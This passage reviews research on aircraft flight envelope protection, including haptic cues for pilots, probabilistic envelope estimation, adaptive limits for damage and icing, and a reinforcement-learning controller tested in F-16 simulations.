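In his doctoral thesis, *Haptic Feedback for Flight Envelope Protection*, Van Baelen concluded that vibrations stronger in one direction can show pilots which way to move the controls and help them learn to stay within limits. Forces that guide the hand improved performance immediately but were more intrusive. He recommended the vibrations for training simulators and the guiding forces for real flight.

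### Limits that adapt

Damage or ice can change the flight envelope, which may leave a fixed limit in the wrong place. The edge of the envelope can also be uncertain on an undamaged aircraft because recovery depends on reaction time, wind and how quickly the control surfaces move. Researchers have proposed protections that account for these factors, but the evidence for the designs described here comes only from simulations.

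*Probabilistic Flight Envelope Estimation with Application to Unstable Over-Actuated Aircraft* (Yin, Chu and colleagues, 2020) treats safety as a matter of degree. The method simulates many flights that begin in steady flight and use extreme control movements. It then runs the equations backwards to find states from which the aircraft can return to steady flight in a given time. States that are common in both sets get a value near 1, and states with few safe paths in or out get a value near 0. The value indicates how many ways the aircraft has to recover, not the chance of avoiding a crash.

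The method produced a seven-dimensional envelope for a model of a tailless fighter with 13 controls. The calculation is too slow to run in flight, so the computer stores results calculated in advance. It gently adjusts the pilot's commands as the aircraft approaches states with fewer ways to recover, whereas a conventional limit acts only at the edge of the envelope. In real-time simulation, this prevented a loss of control during extreme manoeuvres. Intervening earlier and more gently gives the pilot more time to notice a disagreement, but the software also changes the pilot's commands more often.

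Other researchers have proposed storing envelopes for several kinds of damage and interpolating between them. The aircraft would have to identify the failure before it could choose the right limits, and a wrong diagnosis could block control movements the pilot needed. A method for icing estimates the new envelope during flight, but Catak, Altunkaya and colleagues note in *Enhanced Flight Envelope Protection* (2024) that its protection strategy needs careful validation to work in every scenario.

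Their own study used reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and error, to train a neural network that counteracts excessive pitch commands. The network was trained on ten-second simulated flights of an F-16, then compared with a conventional protection in three test manoeuvres. Both kept the aircraft within its limits in the two tests that involved only pitch, though results were mixed on how closely it followed the pilot's commands in the harder of the two. The network performed noticeably better than the conventional protection in the third test, which combined pitching with a fast roll.

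Industry still relies on conventional designs, which engineers must tune by hand but can inspect more easily. Run time assurance would put a verified mechanism above the network, but Catak and colleagues use the network itself as the protection. A mistake in what it has learned could therefore override a pilot who is flying correctly, and three simulated manoeuvres are far too few to rule out such a mistake.
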